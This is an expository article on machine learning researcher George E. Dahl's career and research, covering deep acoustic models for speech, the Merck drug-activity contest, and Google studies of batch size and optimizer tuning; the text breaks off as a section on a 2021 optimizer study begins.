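# George E. Dahl: Career and Research from Hinton's Toronto Lab to Google DeepMind

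## Education, employers and collaborators

George E. Dahl is a machine learning researcher who works on deep neural networks, which are models with several layers of adjustable weights learned from examples. He earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who introduced backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust those weights. As a student, Dahl helped bring deep networks into speech recognition and led the team that won a drug-discovery contest set by Merck. He joined Google in 2015, where he came to focus on which procedures train networks fastest and how to compare them. His last confirmed employer is Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging two AI research groups.

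### How a network learns, and how researchers test it

A network with a single weight is enough to introduce most of the terms that Dahl's work depends on. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight w, and a training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. The right weight is 3, but training has to start from a guess, say w = 1. The network then outputs 2, which is 4 too low. A *loss function* turns the miss into a single number, and training means bringing that number down. A common choice is the square of the miss, here 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss as w changes, which researchers call the gradient: 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger w would lower the loss. The simplest rule for changing the weight is:

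new w = old w − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.05, w moves from 1 to 1.8 and the loss falls from 16 to 5.76. A second step brings w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and later steps bring w closer to 3.

The update rule is the *optimizer*. The learning rate is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that somebody has to choose because the network does not learn it. The choice matters a great deal even here. At a learning rate of 0.25, w jumps past 3 from 1 to 5, then back to 1, and repeats this forever. At 0.3, the loss grows with every step. At 0.001, the weight needs nearly ninety steps to cover half the distance to 3. Comparisons between optimizers are easy to get wrong because anyone who tried this one at only one of those three settings would think it useless.

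Real networks have many weights and examples, so computing the gradient over all the data before every step would be slow. Researchers usually average it over a small group of examples, called a *batch*, whose size is the *batch size*. Stochastic gradient descent is the rule above with randomly drawn batches. Momentum, a common addition, carries part of the previous steps into the next one. Adam, a popular alternative, also adjusts the step size separately for each weight. A *training algorithm* is the whole procedure around the optimizer, including the schedule for changing the learning rate and the way the researcher tunes the settings.

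In an early speech recognition paper, *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs* (2011), Dahl, Yu and colleagues used batches of 256 examples and a momentum of 0.9. In the last stage of training, they set the learning rate to 0.08 for six passes through the data and then cut it to 0.002 for six more, so that the weights changed quickly at first and then settled.

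A network can do well on its training examples by memorizing them, so researchers judge it on held-out data. Dahl and colleagues trained on 32,057 recorded utterances and compared versions of the system on a separate *development set* of 8,777. The winning version's score on that set tends to be a little too good, because picking the best score favours lucky versions. The researchers guarded against this with a separate *test set* of 12,758 utterances and, of their own networks, reported test scores only for those with five layers.

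A *benchmark* is a dataset or set of tasks that many groups share, with an agreed rule for scoring. Most benchmarks measure how good the finished model is. In his later work, Dahl measures how long training takes on a *workload*, a fixed combination of dataset, model, loss function and performance target. The 2011 recognizer could serve as one. It took about four days to train from scratch, and a better training algorithm would reach the same accuracy sooner on the same machine.

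### Swarthmore, Toronto and Microsoft

The earliest paper that appears to be Dahl's is undergraduate research. Dahl, Frassica and Wicentowski (2007), in *SW-AG*, described two programs for lexical substitution, the task of finding words that could replace a marked word in a sentence. In "a bright student", for example, "clever" could replace "bright" but "shiny" could not. One program ranked candidates by how often the words immediately around them matched those around the marked word. The other added a looser comparison of individual words nearby. Neither program first identified the marked word's dictionary sense, and the researchers concluded that this direct method, with little linguistic knowledge built in, was viable. They presented the work at a workshop in Prague in June 2007.

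Swarthmore College, in Pennsylvania, lists the first author as George Dahl of the class of 2008. The college does not appear on George E. Dahl's University of Toronto page or his Google Research staff profile, so the identification rests on the name, the subject and the dates, which fit well. Language processing is one of the three subjects of his doctoral thesis, and his first Toronto papers date from 2009 and 2010.

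Hinton had been supervising work on speech since the 1980s. His PhD student Peter Brown wrote a 1987 thesis on acoustic modeling, the component of speech recognition that estimates which sounds a stretch of audio contains. When the group returned to the problem, Dahl worked with Abdel-rahman Mohamed, a doctoral student whom Hinton advised together with Gerald Penn. At a workshop in 2009, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton presented a deep network for recognizing phones, the individual sounds of speech. Mohamed graduated in 2013 with a thesis on deep acoustic models.

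Navdeep Jaitly, who shared an office with Dahl, also wrote his thesis on speech and graduated in 2014. Ruslan Salakhutdinov had finished his doctorate at Toronto in 2009 and returned as an assistant professor after two years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the University of Toronto's *Brief Biosketch*. Both men worked with Dahl on predicting the activity of drug molecules, the subject of the Merck contest.

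Dahl's interest in training methods also dates from these years. With guidance from Ilya Sutskever, another of Hinton's students, he wrote and released a version of Hessian-free optimization, an update method that uses both the slope of the loss and how that slope changes. In 2013 he co-wrote a paper on how starting weights and momentum affect deep learning. Outside Hinton's group, he published with Ryan Prescott Adams on recommendation-style prediction problems in 2010, and with Adams and Hugo Larochelle on modeling words in 2012.

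During an internship at Microsoft Research, Dahl did the speech recognition work that established his reputation, with co-authors Dong Yu, Li Deng and Alex Acero of the speech group in Redmond, Washington. Microsoft had recordings from its Bing mobile voice search application, as well as strong conventional recognizers to compare against. Toronto contributed a method for preparing a deep network before its main training, which Hinton had developed with two colleagues, and a software library by another student, Volodymyr Mnih, that let the calculations run on a graphics processor. Dahl and his colleagues found that the graphics processor made training about 30 times faster, cutting it from months to days. The same four researchers then wrote a longer journal version, *Context-Dependent Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, which won a 2013 best paper award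 from the IEEE Signal Processing Society.

Dahl defended his thesis at the end of March 2015, according to Robohub's introduction to a podcast interview with him that April. The thesis covers speech recognition, computational chemistry and text processing. Dahl says it also explains his "own personal approach to machine learning" to non-specialists. In July 2015 he released another software library for deep networks. He has since written on his web page that visitors probably do not want most of his old code and should use something like JAX, Google's newer software for the same purpose.

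### Google Brain, 2015 to 2023

Dahl joined the Brain team, Google's deep learning research group, in 2015, according to Google Research. His old colleague Jaitly had become a research scientist on the same team, according to Jaitly's University of Toronto page. Hinton worked half-time for Google from 2013 to 2023, according to his University of Toronto biography, so he and Dahl overlapped there for about eight years. The two published together again in 2018, in a paper with Rohan Anil as first author, on training copies of a network in parallel while each copy learns partly from the others' predictions.

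His role on papers changed, though. In machine learning, the last author listed is usually the project's senior researcher. ML Anthology's *Dahl, George E*, an incomplete catalogue of his papers, lists seven from 2017 onward, and he is the last author on four of them.

Justin Gilmer was first author of the earliest of the four papers, a 2017 study of networks that predict the quantum-chemical properties of molecules. He later worked with Dahl on why training becomes unstable and on choosing hyperparameters. Christopher Shallue led the large 2019 study of batch size and co-wrote a companion paper that used a simplified mathematical model to explain which optimizers benefit most from large batches. The catalogue lists Zachary Nado as Dahl's co-author from 2023, on papers about optimizer behavior, tuning and benchmarking.

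Dahl's work at Google included a sideline in medicine and biology. He co-authored two papers on finding breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, and a 2022 study of fetal ultrasound in the United States and Zambia. The ultrasound system estimated the age of a pregnancy at least as accurately as the standard measurements, with an average error 1.4 days smaller over 406 cases, and ran on a mobile phone in under three seconds. In a 2021 paper on aptamers, short strands of genetic material that bind to a chosen target, neural networks helped generate new binders at 448 times the rate of the laboratory screening method alone. These were large collaborations (the ultrasound paper has more than twenty authors), and the publication lists do not show what Dahl contributed.

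### The merger and his present post

On April 20, 2023, Google announced that it was combining the Brain team, part of Google Research, with DeepMind, the laboratory Demis Hassabis had led since its founding in 2010. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, advising both Google DeepMind and Google Research. Google Research continued under James Manyika, covering areas such as algorithms and theory, quantum computing, health and climate.

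Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the main reason for the consolidation was that one team backed by Google's computing resources would make faster progress. Hassabis gave a similar reason in the note to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023) and added that the company needed to simplify how it made decisions. The first large project Pichai named was a series of powerful models that would handle several kinds of data. The consolidation continued in 2024, when Pichai announced in Google's *Building for our AI future* that more teams would come together.

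The merger changed the name of Dahl's employer, but he kept working on the same subject. The bibliography *George E. Dahl* lists at least 41 papers by him since 2010. Those from 2024 and 2025 all deal with training algorithms or hyperparameter tuning, as did much of his work in Brain's last years. None is a medical or biological paper. Health research stayed with Google Research after the merger, which may partly explain this, but his work had been moving toward training methods since about 2018.

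The clearest record of the group around Dahl is *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the first competition held with AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms. Priya Kasimbeg of Google DeepMind and Frank Schneider of the University of Tübingen contributed equally and are joint first authors. The other Google DeepMind authors are Nado, Sourabh Medapati and Dahl, who is the last and corresponding author. The remaining authors work at Meta and at universities and institutes in Britain, Germany and Canada. Kasimbeg was also first author, and Dahl last, on a second 2025 paper, about training algorithms that need no hyperparameters.

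Dahl's Toronto page and Google profile are out of date, since both still place him on the Brain team, which no longer exists under that name. The latest dated confirmation of where he works is from July 2025, when he advertised a job on his team, which studies training algorithms, so he is probably still there in late 2026.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, in August 2026, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Dean left at the same time to co-found a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Oriol Vinyals, who co-wrote the 2017 chemistry paper with Gilmer and Dahl, was among those who joined him. Nolan does not list Dahl among the departures, but she names only prominent executives and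 researchers, so his absence from her article is weak evidence that he stayed.

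## Deep networks for speech and for molecules

In his student work on speech and drug molecules, Dahl and his collaborators replaced well-tuned statistical methods with deep networks. Both cases raise the question of how much of the gain came from the networks' depth.

### The older recognizer and its weak point

Speech recognizers in the 2000s cut a recording into overlapping frames, each about 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the one before. They summarized each frame in 39 numbers, 13 describing the sound and 26 describing how those 13 were changing.

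A hidden Markov model handled the timing. It represents a word as a chain of states, typically three for each phone, with probabilities for staying in each state or moving to the next. A slowly spoken word stays in its states for more frames. The states are called "hidden" because the recognizer must infer them from the sound.

For each state, a Gaussian mixture scored how well a frame fitted. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped curve around one typical value, and a mixture adds several together so that a state can cover several ways of making the same sound. The recognizer then searched for the words that gave the highest value of

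p(sound | words) × p(words)

The mixtures and the Markov model supplied the first factor, and a separate language model supplied the second, which is how likely the words are apart from the evidence in the recording.

Mixtures are easy to train, but they use data inefficiently, as Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton explained in *Acoustic Modeling using Deep Belief Networks*. If the low frequencies of a frame can show any of 10 patterns and the high frequencies can independently show any of 10 others, a mixture needs a component for each of the 100 combinations, because it assumes that a single component produced the whole frame. A model that can combine causes needs only 20 parts, and each part learns from far more of the data.

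### Putting a network in place of the mixtures

The Toronto group kept the Markov model and replaced only the scoring. Their network took in 11 neighboring frames, or 429 numbers, and gave the probability that the middle frame belonged to each of 183 states, three for each of 61 phones. An existing recognizer supplied the training labels by matching each frame of a transcribed recording to a state.

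Networks with many layers were hard to train from random weights, so the researchers began with *pre-training*, which uses the sound and ignores the labels. They treated the input and the first hidden layer as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer model with connections between the layers and none within them. A window of speech switches some hidden units on, the hidden units produce a reconstruction of the window, and the reconstruction then sets the hidden units again. Each weight changes according to

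change in wᵢⱼ ∝ ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for real speech − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for the reconstruction

Here ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ measures how strongly input i and hidden unit j are active together, on average. The rule strengthens a connection when its two units are more active together on real speech than on the model's own imitation of it. After training the first layer, the researchers used its activity as the data for a second layer, and so on. Then they added an output layer and trained the whole network on the labels with backpropagation. They reasoned that a window of sound contains much more information than its label, so the labels should be needed only to adjust features that the network had already found.

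One conversion remained. The network estimates the probability of a state given the sound, while the Markov model needs the reverse. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state)

The term p(sound) is the same for every candidate sentence, so it drops out, leaving a division by each state's frequency. This division made no difference in the Toronto experiments, but Dahl and colleagues later found it very important on recordings with long silences.

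### Phone error rates on TIMIT

The first tests used TIMIT, a standard set of recorded sentences with phone-by-phone labels. The phone error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra phones as a percentage of the phones in the correct transcript. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton trained on 462 speakers and tested on 24 others. They reported an error rate of 23.0%, against 24.4% for the best earlier system in their comparison.

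That result was a little less impressive than it looks. Three versions of the network tied on the development set at about 22.0%, but their test scores ranged from 23.0% to 23.7%, and the researchers reported the lowest. Their comparison also left out a strong competing system. Microsoft researchers noted in *Summary and Future Directions* (2016), a book chapter on the period, that a mixture system with context-dependent states and a better training criterion had reached 21.7%.

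The longer paper brought the network's error rate down to 20.7%. The biggest change was to give the network 40 measurements of energy at different frequencies instead of the usual 13-number summary. That summary suits mixtures, which cope badly with correlated inputs, but it discards detail. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, attribute a reduction of 1.7 percentage points to this change. Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues (2010), in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, reached 20.5% with a more elaborate first layer. The Microsoft chapter puts the best mixture system at 20.0%, so the TIMIT results alone were not a decisive reason to switch to networks.

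Pre-training did help there, but only when the network was deep. With one hidden layer, Mohamed and colleagues got an error rate of 24.5% with pre-training and 24.4% without it. With six layers, they got 22.4% with pre-training and 23.4% when starting from random weights.

### Voice search and context-dependent states

The voice search study at Microsoft used much harder material. People asked their phones for businesses and places, and the recordings included music, background talk, accents and hesitations. The vocabulary had 65,000 words. Because the average request was only about two words long, the researchers measured sentence accuracy, the percentage of requests that the system got entirely right.

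They also changed what the network predicted. A phone sounds different depending on its neighbors, as the "t" in "tea" and "tree" does. Conventional recognizers already had separate states for phones in different contexts, with similar ones merged to keep the number manageable. Dahl and colleagues trained their network to predict 761 of these merged states directly. Their results separate the effect of this choice from the effect of depth:

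| Acoustic model | States | Hidden layers | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Gaussian mixtures | Context-dependent | – | 65.5% | 63.8% |
| Pre-trained network | Single phones | 1 | 59.3% | – |
| Pre-trained network | Single phones | 3 | 64.2% | – |
| Network from random weights | Context-dependent | 1 | 68.0% | – |
| Pre-trained network | Context-dependent | 1 | 68.1% | – |
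| Pre-trained network | Context-dependent | 3 | 69.6% | – |
| Pre-trained network | Context-dependent | 5 | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Same, with improved labels and timing | Context-dependent | 5 | 71.8% | 69.6% |

Context-dependent states raised the one-layer network's score by 8.8 points, and four more layers added only 2.2. Even a one-layer network without pre-training beat the best mixtures. Depth still helped in a way that size alone did not, since a single layer of about 16,000 units, with slightly more weights than the five-layer network, reached only 68.6% on the development set. For the last row, the researchers used a trained network to relabel the frames and then trained again on the better labels.

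The final system, trained on 24 hours of speech, made 16% fewer sentence errors than the best mixtures. An earlier mixture system trained on 2,100 hours had reached 62.9% accuracy on the same test, although it used a weaker training criterion and many of its transcripts were unchecked.

The work later won an award, but it attracted little notice at first. According to *Summary and Future Directions*, speech researchers remembered that neural networks had failed to displace mixtures in the 1990s, and they wanted stronger evidence than a private Microsoft dataset. They got it in September 2011, when Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft applied the same design to Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations, with 309 hours of training data. The word error rate fell from 23.6% to 16.1%. Depth mattered much more here. Hinton and colleagues report error rates of 22.4% for a network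 with one hidden layer and 17.1% for a network with seven hidden layers and the same number of weights.

### Were these the first deep acoustic models?

Dahl writes on his Toronto page that he and his collaborators trained "the first successful deep acoustic models". The wording in his Google Research profile, "some of the first", is more cautious and easier to defend.

Speech recognition systems had used neural networks since the late 1980s, and the hybrid of a network with a Markov model dates from the early 1990s. By 1994 Steve Renals and colleagues had a context-dependent version. Most of these networks had one hidden layer, so a deep network for speech could still be new. In 2006, however, Petr Schwarz and colleagues built a system in which several networks fed their outputs into another. It reached a phone error rate of 21.48% on the complete TIMIT test set. Mohamed and colleagues discounted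 that result because the system used non-standard speech units, which probably made the task easier. If a stack of separately trained networks counts as a deep network, Schwarz and colleagues had one first.

The researchers made a narrower formal claim, that theirs was, as far as they knew, the first acoustic model with several generatively pre-trained layers. Hinton and colleagues, including Dahl, likewise call the voice search system the first success for such networks on a large-vocabulary task. Because Dahl co-authored their paper, it is not independent support, but nothing in the earlier work contradicts it.

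Pre-training, which makes the narrow claim true, turned out to matter least. On Switchboard it improved the error rate by less than one point. By 2012, research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had concluded in a joint paper that most of the gain came from using neighboring frames and predicting context-dependent states. Starting from carefully scaled random weights saved much of the same training time with less effort. The broader result held up well. At Google, a deep network cut word errors on voice input from 16.0% to 12.3%, even though the mixture system had more training data.

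Recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier frames, soon outperformed this design. In 2014 Google researchers reported that a recurrent network with 13 million weights had a word error rate of 9.7% on a large voice search task, compared with 10.4% for the best network of the older kind, which had 85 million weights.

### From speech to the Merck contest

Dahl's 2015 thesis collects his work on speech, chemistry and text, and includes some material he did not publish elsewhere. The chemistry work grew out of a contest that the drug company Merck ran in 2012 on Kaggle, a website for data-prediction competitions.

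The task, called QSAR (quantitative structure-activity relationship), was to predict a molecule's biological activity from a numerical description of its structure. Merck supplied 15 datasets, each with about 2,000 to 50,000 molecules. Some recorded how strongly molecules acted on a target such as HIV protease, and others recorded properties such as how much of a drug binds to proteins in the blood. Each description listed counts of atom pairs, such as one type of atom a certain number of bonds away from another. Merck disguised the names of these features to protect its compounds, so contestants could make little use of any knowledge of chemistry.

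For each dataset, contestants received the 75% of molecules that Merck had tested first and had to predict the activities of the 25% it tested later. This is harder than predicting a random 25%, because chemists move on to new kinds of molecule, but it is much closer to how a drug company uses such models.

PMLive, a pharmaceutical news site, reported that Dahl, Navdeep Jaitly, Christopher Jordan-Squire and Ruslan Salakhutdinov shared the first prize of $22,000. Their entry combined deep networks with gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors, and Gaussian processes, which predict from a molecule's similarity to known ones. Merck's usual method was the random forest, which averages many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data.

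### What the "17%" means

The contest score was R², averaged over the 15 datasets. With p for the predicted activity of a test molecule, m for the measured one and bars for averages, it is

R² = [Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄)]² / [Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

This is the squared correlation between prediction and measurement. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a sloping line and 0 when there is no linear relation. The score doesn't drop if every prediction is too high by the same amount, which is acceptable when the aim is to decide which molecules to test first.

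The winning entry raised the mean R² from 0.42 for random forests to 0.49, according to *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships* (Ma, Sheridan and colleagues, 2015). This is a relative gain of 17%, the figure in the title of Kaggle's *Case Study*. *Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* (Dahl, Jaitly and Salakhutdinov, 2014) gives about 15%. Rounding can explain the difference, because the random forests' score was 0.423 to three places, and a winning score that rounds to 0.49 could be 15% to 17% higher. Both percentages sound larger than the change in practice, which was from accounting for 42% of the variation in activity, on average, to accounting for 49%.

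### Dropout and multi-task training

The networks were very large for the amount of data. A network with 8,000 input features and three hidden layers of 2,000 units has more than 24 million weights, and some datasets had only a few thousand molecules. A network that large can easily memorize so small a training set.

Dahl's team countered this with *dropout*, a recent technique from Hinton's group that switches off a random selection of units at each training update. Because a unit cannot depend on any particular other unit being present, it has to learn something useful in many combinations. Dropout also works roughly like training a huge number of smaller, overlapping networks and averaging their predictions. Merck later recommended switching off 25% of the units in each of the first three hidden layers and 10% in the fourth.

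In *multi-task training*, one network learns to predict the results of several assays, or laboratory tests, at once. The assays share the network's hidden layers, but each has its own output unit. Most molecules have a result for only one assay, so training corrects only the output whose true value is known, along with the layers beneath it. The largest assay would dominate if the data were simply pooled, so Dahl and colleagues controlled how much of each training batch came from each assay. With seven assays, for example, a batch of 80 could contain 20 molecules from the assay of most interest and 10 from each of the others.

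At Merck, Ma and colleagues found that joint training improved results on average but worsened them on the two largest datasets, which suggests that it mainly makes up for a shortage of data. They could not fully explain the benefit. About 85% of the molecules appeared in only one dataset, so the benefit did not come simply from training on the same molecules more often.

### Objections and Merck's reply

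The blog post *AI in Drug Discovery* (2018) cites the Merck paper and argues that deep networks built on standard molecular descriptions gave "at best" a modest improvement. Ma and colleagues had anticipated this criticism. They conceded that the gain "might not seem large", but wrote that in ten years they had seldom seen any method beat random forests so consistently.

Their follow-up also measured how the networks performed alone, which the contest result could not show because it came from a blend of methods. A single network design, with the same settings for every dataset, reached a mean R² of 0.496 and beat random forests on 13 of the 15. However, Ma and colleagues had compared settings by their scores on the test sets, so this figure is probably somewhat too high. Their 15 additional datasets provide a better check because they played no part in choosing the settings, and the researchers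 reported that the settings proved useful there too.

The additional datasets also partly address a criticism from Sepp Hochreiter of Johannes Kepler University Linz. He thought the win by "Hinton's group" showed the potential of deep learning, but called the scale of the contest data unrealistically small. The new datasets ranged from 2,763 to 318,795 molecules. Each still covered only one assay, however, and Hochreiter was interested in predicting which of many biological targets a molecule will affect.

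It is harder to tell whether the models help chemists. Dahl and colleagues acknowledged that people in the field often prefer methods that show which features of a molecule matter and how uncertain a prediction is, both of which are difficult with a large network. Ma and colleagues replied that companies mostly use these models to rank large numbers of compounds, for which an R² of only about 0.3 can be useful. By that standard, some improvements were still too small to make the predictions useful. For bioavailability in rats, the share of a dose that reaches the bloodstream, R² rose from 0.098 to 0.168. For thrombin, a protein involved in blood clotting, it rose from 0.222 to 0.375, above the threshold.

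In the follow-up, a network with one hidden layer of just 12 units did as well as random forests on average. Ma and colleagues took this to mean that much of the advantage came from dropout and from using all of the thousands of input features. Four layers did best, but pre-training lowered R² by 0.019 on average. The pre-training result fits what happened in speech, though it was not a full test because their software could pre-train only an older type of unit.

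### Message passing between atoms

The Merck networks learned from feature lists that chemists had designed. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), Justin Gilmer, Samuel Schoenholz, Patrick Riley, Oriol Vinyals and Dahl studied networks that take a molecule's atoms and bonds as input. They showed that several existing designs were variations on a single scheme, which they called message passing.

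Each atom v starts with a list of numbers, hᵥ, that records facts such as its element. In every round, it collects a message from each neighbor w and then updates its own list:

mᵥ = Σ M(hᵥ, h_w, e_vw)

new hᵥ = U(hᵥ, mᵥ)

Here e_vw describes the bond between the two atoms, and the network learns the functions M and U. After one round, an atom's numbers reflect its immediate neighbors, and after three rounds they reflect atoms up to three bonds away. A final function combines the numbers for all the atoms into one prediction, which doesn't depend on the order in which the atoms are listed. In the most accurate version, unbonded atoms also exchanged messages, and the network received the distance between each pair of atoms.

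The team tested the scheme on QM9, a benchmark of about 134,000 small organic molecules with 13 properties calculated by an approximate quantum-mechanical method. Their best model had the lowest error at the time on all 13 properties and came within "chemical accuracy", the margin of error chemists usually accept, on 11. These errors measure how closely the model matches the calculated values, which themselves differ from laboratory measurements. Networks that build in three-dimensional geometry, including how directional quantities turn when a molecule rotates, have since reached lower errors on QM9.

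## Studies of training speed and evaluation at Google Brain

In both speech and chemistry, pre-training mattered less than Dahl and his colleagues had first thought. Many researchers believed that simple gradient steps could not train very deep networks from random weights. James Martens had shown in 2010 that Hessian-free optimization, a more complicated method that Dahl also programmed, could do it. Dahl then worked with Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) on a more direct test of what a deep network needs in order to train. In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, they asked whether the simple method had failed only because people had set it up badly.

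### Momentum and starting weights

The researchers, who included Dahl and Hinton, changed two things. They connected each unit to only 15 randomly chosen units in the layer before, so that its total input did not grow with the size of that layer. They also used much stronger momentum than usual:

v ← μv − learning rate × gradient

w ← w + v

Here v is the current step and μ sets how much of the previous step carries over. A variant called Nesterov momentum takes the gradient at w + μv, where the old step would move the weights, so it corrects a bad step sooner. The team raised μ gradually from 0.5 to as high as 0.999.

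They tried this on three standard autoencoders, networks of 7 to 11 layers that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The table gives the squared reconstruction error on the training data.

| Task | No momentum | Best Nesterov momentum | Hessian-free, 2010 | Hessian-free, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.48 | 0.074 | 0.11 | 0.058 |
| Handwritten digits | 2.1 | 0.73 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
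| Faces | 36.4 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 7.5 |

The simple method beat the 2010 results, although the comparison is not quite fair because the 2010 runs included a penalty on large weights. It did slightly worse than the improved Hessian-free version on all three tasks. On recurrent networks, Hessian-free optimization also gave moderately better results, with less careful starting weights.

The error depended heavily on the starting weights and the momentum coefficient, μ. In one test, halving the size of the starting weights raised the error from 0.074 to 16. On the faces task, lowering μ to 0.9 for the last 1,000 of 750,000 updates cut the error from 10.83 to 7.7, but lowering it too early did harm.

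### How batch size affects training time

At Google, Dahl and his colleagues studied tuning on a far larger scale. Specialized hardware can split a large batch across many processors, so a training step takes barely longer than with a small batch. Larger batches therefore speed up training if they reduce the number of steps needed. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) measured how much increasing the batch size reduces the number of steps in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*.

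For each workload, they set a goal error on held-out data and counted the steps needed to reach it at each batch size. They retuned the learning rate for each batch size, along with the momentum and learning-rate schedule where the workload used them. They usually ran 100 trials with different settings and kept the fastest. If the best settings were near the edge of the search range, they searched again. In total, they trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, counting each optimizer separately, with datasets ranging from 45,000 images to about 26 billion sentences.

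Every workload followed the same pattern. For example, ResNet-8, a small image network, might need 16,000 steps with Nesterov momentum at a batch size of 16 to train on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. (The step counts are invented, but the batch size at which the pattern changes was measured.) Each doubling of the batch halves the steps, to 8,000 at 32 and eventually 1,000 at 256. The network always processes 256,000 examples, so the total computation stays the same while training finishes 16 times sooner. Shallue and colleagues call this *perfect scaling*. Beyond 256 the gains shrink, so a batch of 512 might need 650 steps instead of 500. Eventually a larger batch saves no steps.

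Plain stochastic gradient descent scaled perfectly only up to a batch size of 16 on the same network and data. Momentum made no difference to speed at batch sizes small enough for both optimizers to scale perfectly, and helped only at larger ones.

Perfect scaling ended at batch sizes from 16 to 8,192, and the largest useful batch size ranged from about 512 to 65,536. These limits depended most on the type of network and the optimizer, while the number of training examples had no consistent effect. The team also found no reliable support for popular shortcuts such as doubling the learning rate whenever the batch size doubles. They advised tuning everything again at each new batch size, which takes a lot of computation. OpenAI reported that researchers can approximately predict the largest useful batch size with less computation by using the gradient noise scale, which measures how much gradients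 vary between examples.

### Do large batches harm quality?

Some earlier researchers had concluded that large batches produce worse models, while others had found no harm. Shallue and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to two features of those experiments.

Several groups that compared batch sizes had tuned the learning rate at one batch size and used a formula to set it at the others, which favored batch sizes near the one they had tuned. The training budget also biased comparisons. If every run makes the same number of passes through the data, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates, so the larger batch can match the smaller one only under perfect scaling, where it also needs half as many updates. In 2018, Dominic Masters and Carlo Luschi had found that ResNet-8 performed worse on CIFAR-10 at batch sizes above 16. They had used plain stochastic gradient descent and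 a fixed number of passes, so their result marks the point where perfect scaling ends for that optimizer. Fixing the number of updates instead favors larger batches, because they then process more data.

On two small image datasets, where the team could train almost until improvement stopped, batch size made little or no difference to the final error, though large batches sometimes required extra measures to keep the network from memorizing the training data. On ImageNet, a set of over a million labeled photographs, a larger network could not reach its target error at batch sizes above 16,384 until the researchers softened the training labels slightly.

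This is good evidence that large batches don't have to harm quality, at least for the kinds of network in the study. It is weaker evidence about how easily a practitioner will get the same result, because the team chose the search ranges by hand and reported only the fastest trial. A batch size at which one trial in 100 succeeded therefore looks as good as one at which all 100 did.

### Comparing optimizers

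Uneven tuning also affects comparisons between optimizers. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) started from the observation that some optimizers contain others as special cases. For example, momentum with μ set to zero is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), so fully tuned momentum cannot do worse than SGD.

Adam contains momentum in a less obvious way. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, its rule for each weight is

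step = learning rate × m / (√s + ε)

where m is a running average of recent gradients and s is a running average of their squares. Most people leave ε at a tiny value such as 0.00000001 and treat it as a safeguard against division by zero. Suppose that √s is 0.01 for one weight and 1 for another. With a tiny ε, Adam divides the first weight's step by 0.01 and the second's by 1, a hundredfold difference. With ε = 1,000 it divides them by 1,000.01 and 1,001, which are almost equal. If the learning rate rises to compensate, Adam now behaves like momentum. A researcher who tunes ε along with everything else should therefore never find that Adam loses to momentum.

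Ashia Wilson and colleagues reported in 2017 that Adam gave worse results on new data than stochastic gradient descent, but they had tuned only the learning rate and how it decayed. Choi and colleagues reran one of these experiments with the original code and got the same ranking. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error.

They then repeated part of a 2019 benchmark by Frank Schneider and colleagues. When they tuned only the learning rate, Adam did worse than momentum on an image network, and plain stochastic gradient descent did slightly better than both on a language model trained on *War and Peace*. When they tuned all the settings, Adam did best on both models, followed by momentum and then stochastic gradient descent.

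In their main experiments, with six optimizers on four workloads, a more general optimizer never did measurably worse than its special cases. The choice of optimizer sometimes hardly mattered, but on a Transformer language model Adam reached the goal error in 60% as many steps as momentum. The best values of ε across the four workloads spanned ten orders of magnitude, so no single default could have suited them all.

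The obvious objection is that an optimizer with more settings takes more work to tune, because there is a larger space to search. With unlimited trials, the more general optimizer must win or tie by definition, so the useful question is how many trials it needs. Choi and colleagues allowed 10, 50 or 100 trials depending on the workload, and noticed afterward that fewer than 20 would often have been enough. That count excludes the preliminary runs they used to narrow the search and the experience behind their first guesses, which they admitted they could not easily quantify. Their results support tuning every setting of Adam when tens of runs are possible, but do not show that Adam is the better choice for someone limited to three.

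### The 2021 "reality check"

LARS and LAMB are optimizers that rescale the update separately for each layer of a network. Both were developed for training with very large batches and became popular. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) tested whether older methods could do the same job with equally careful tuning.

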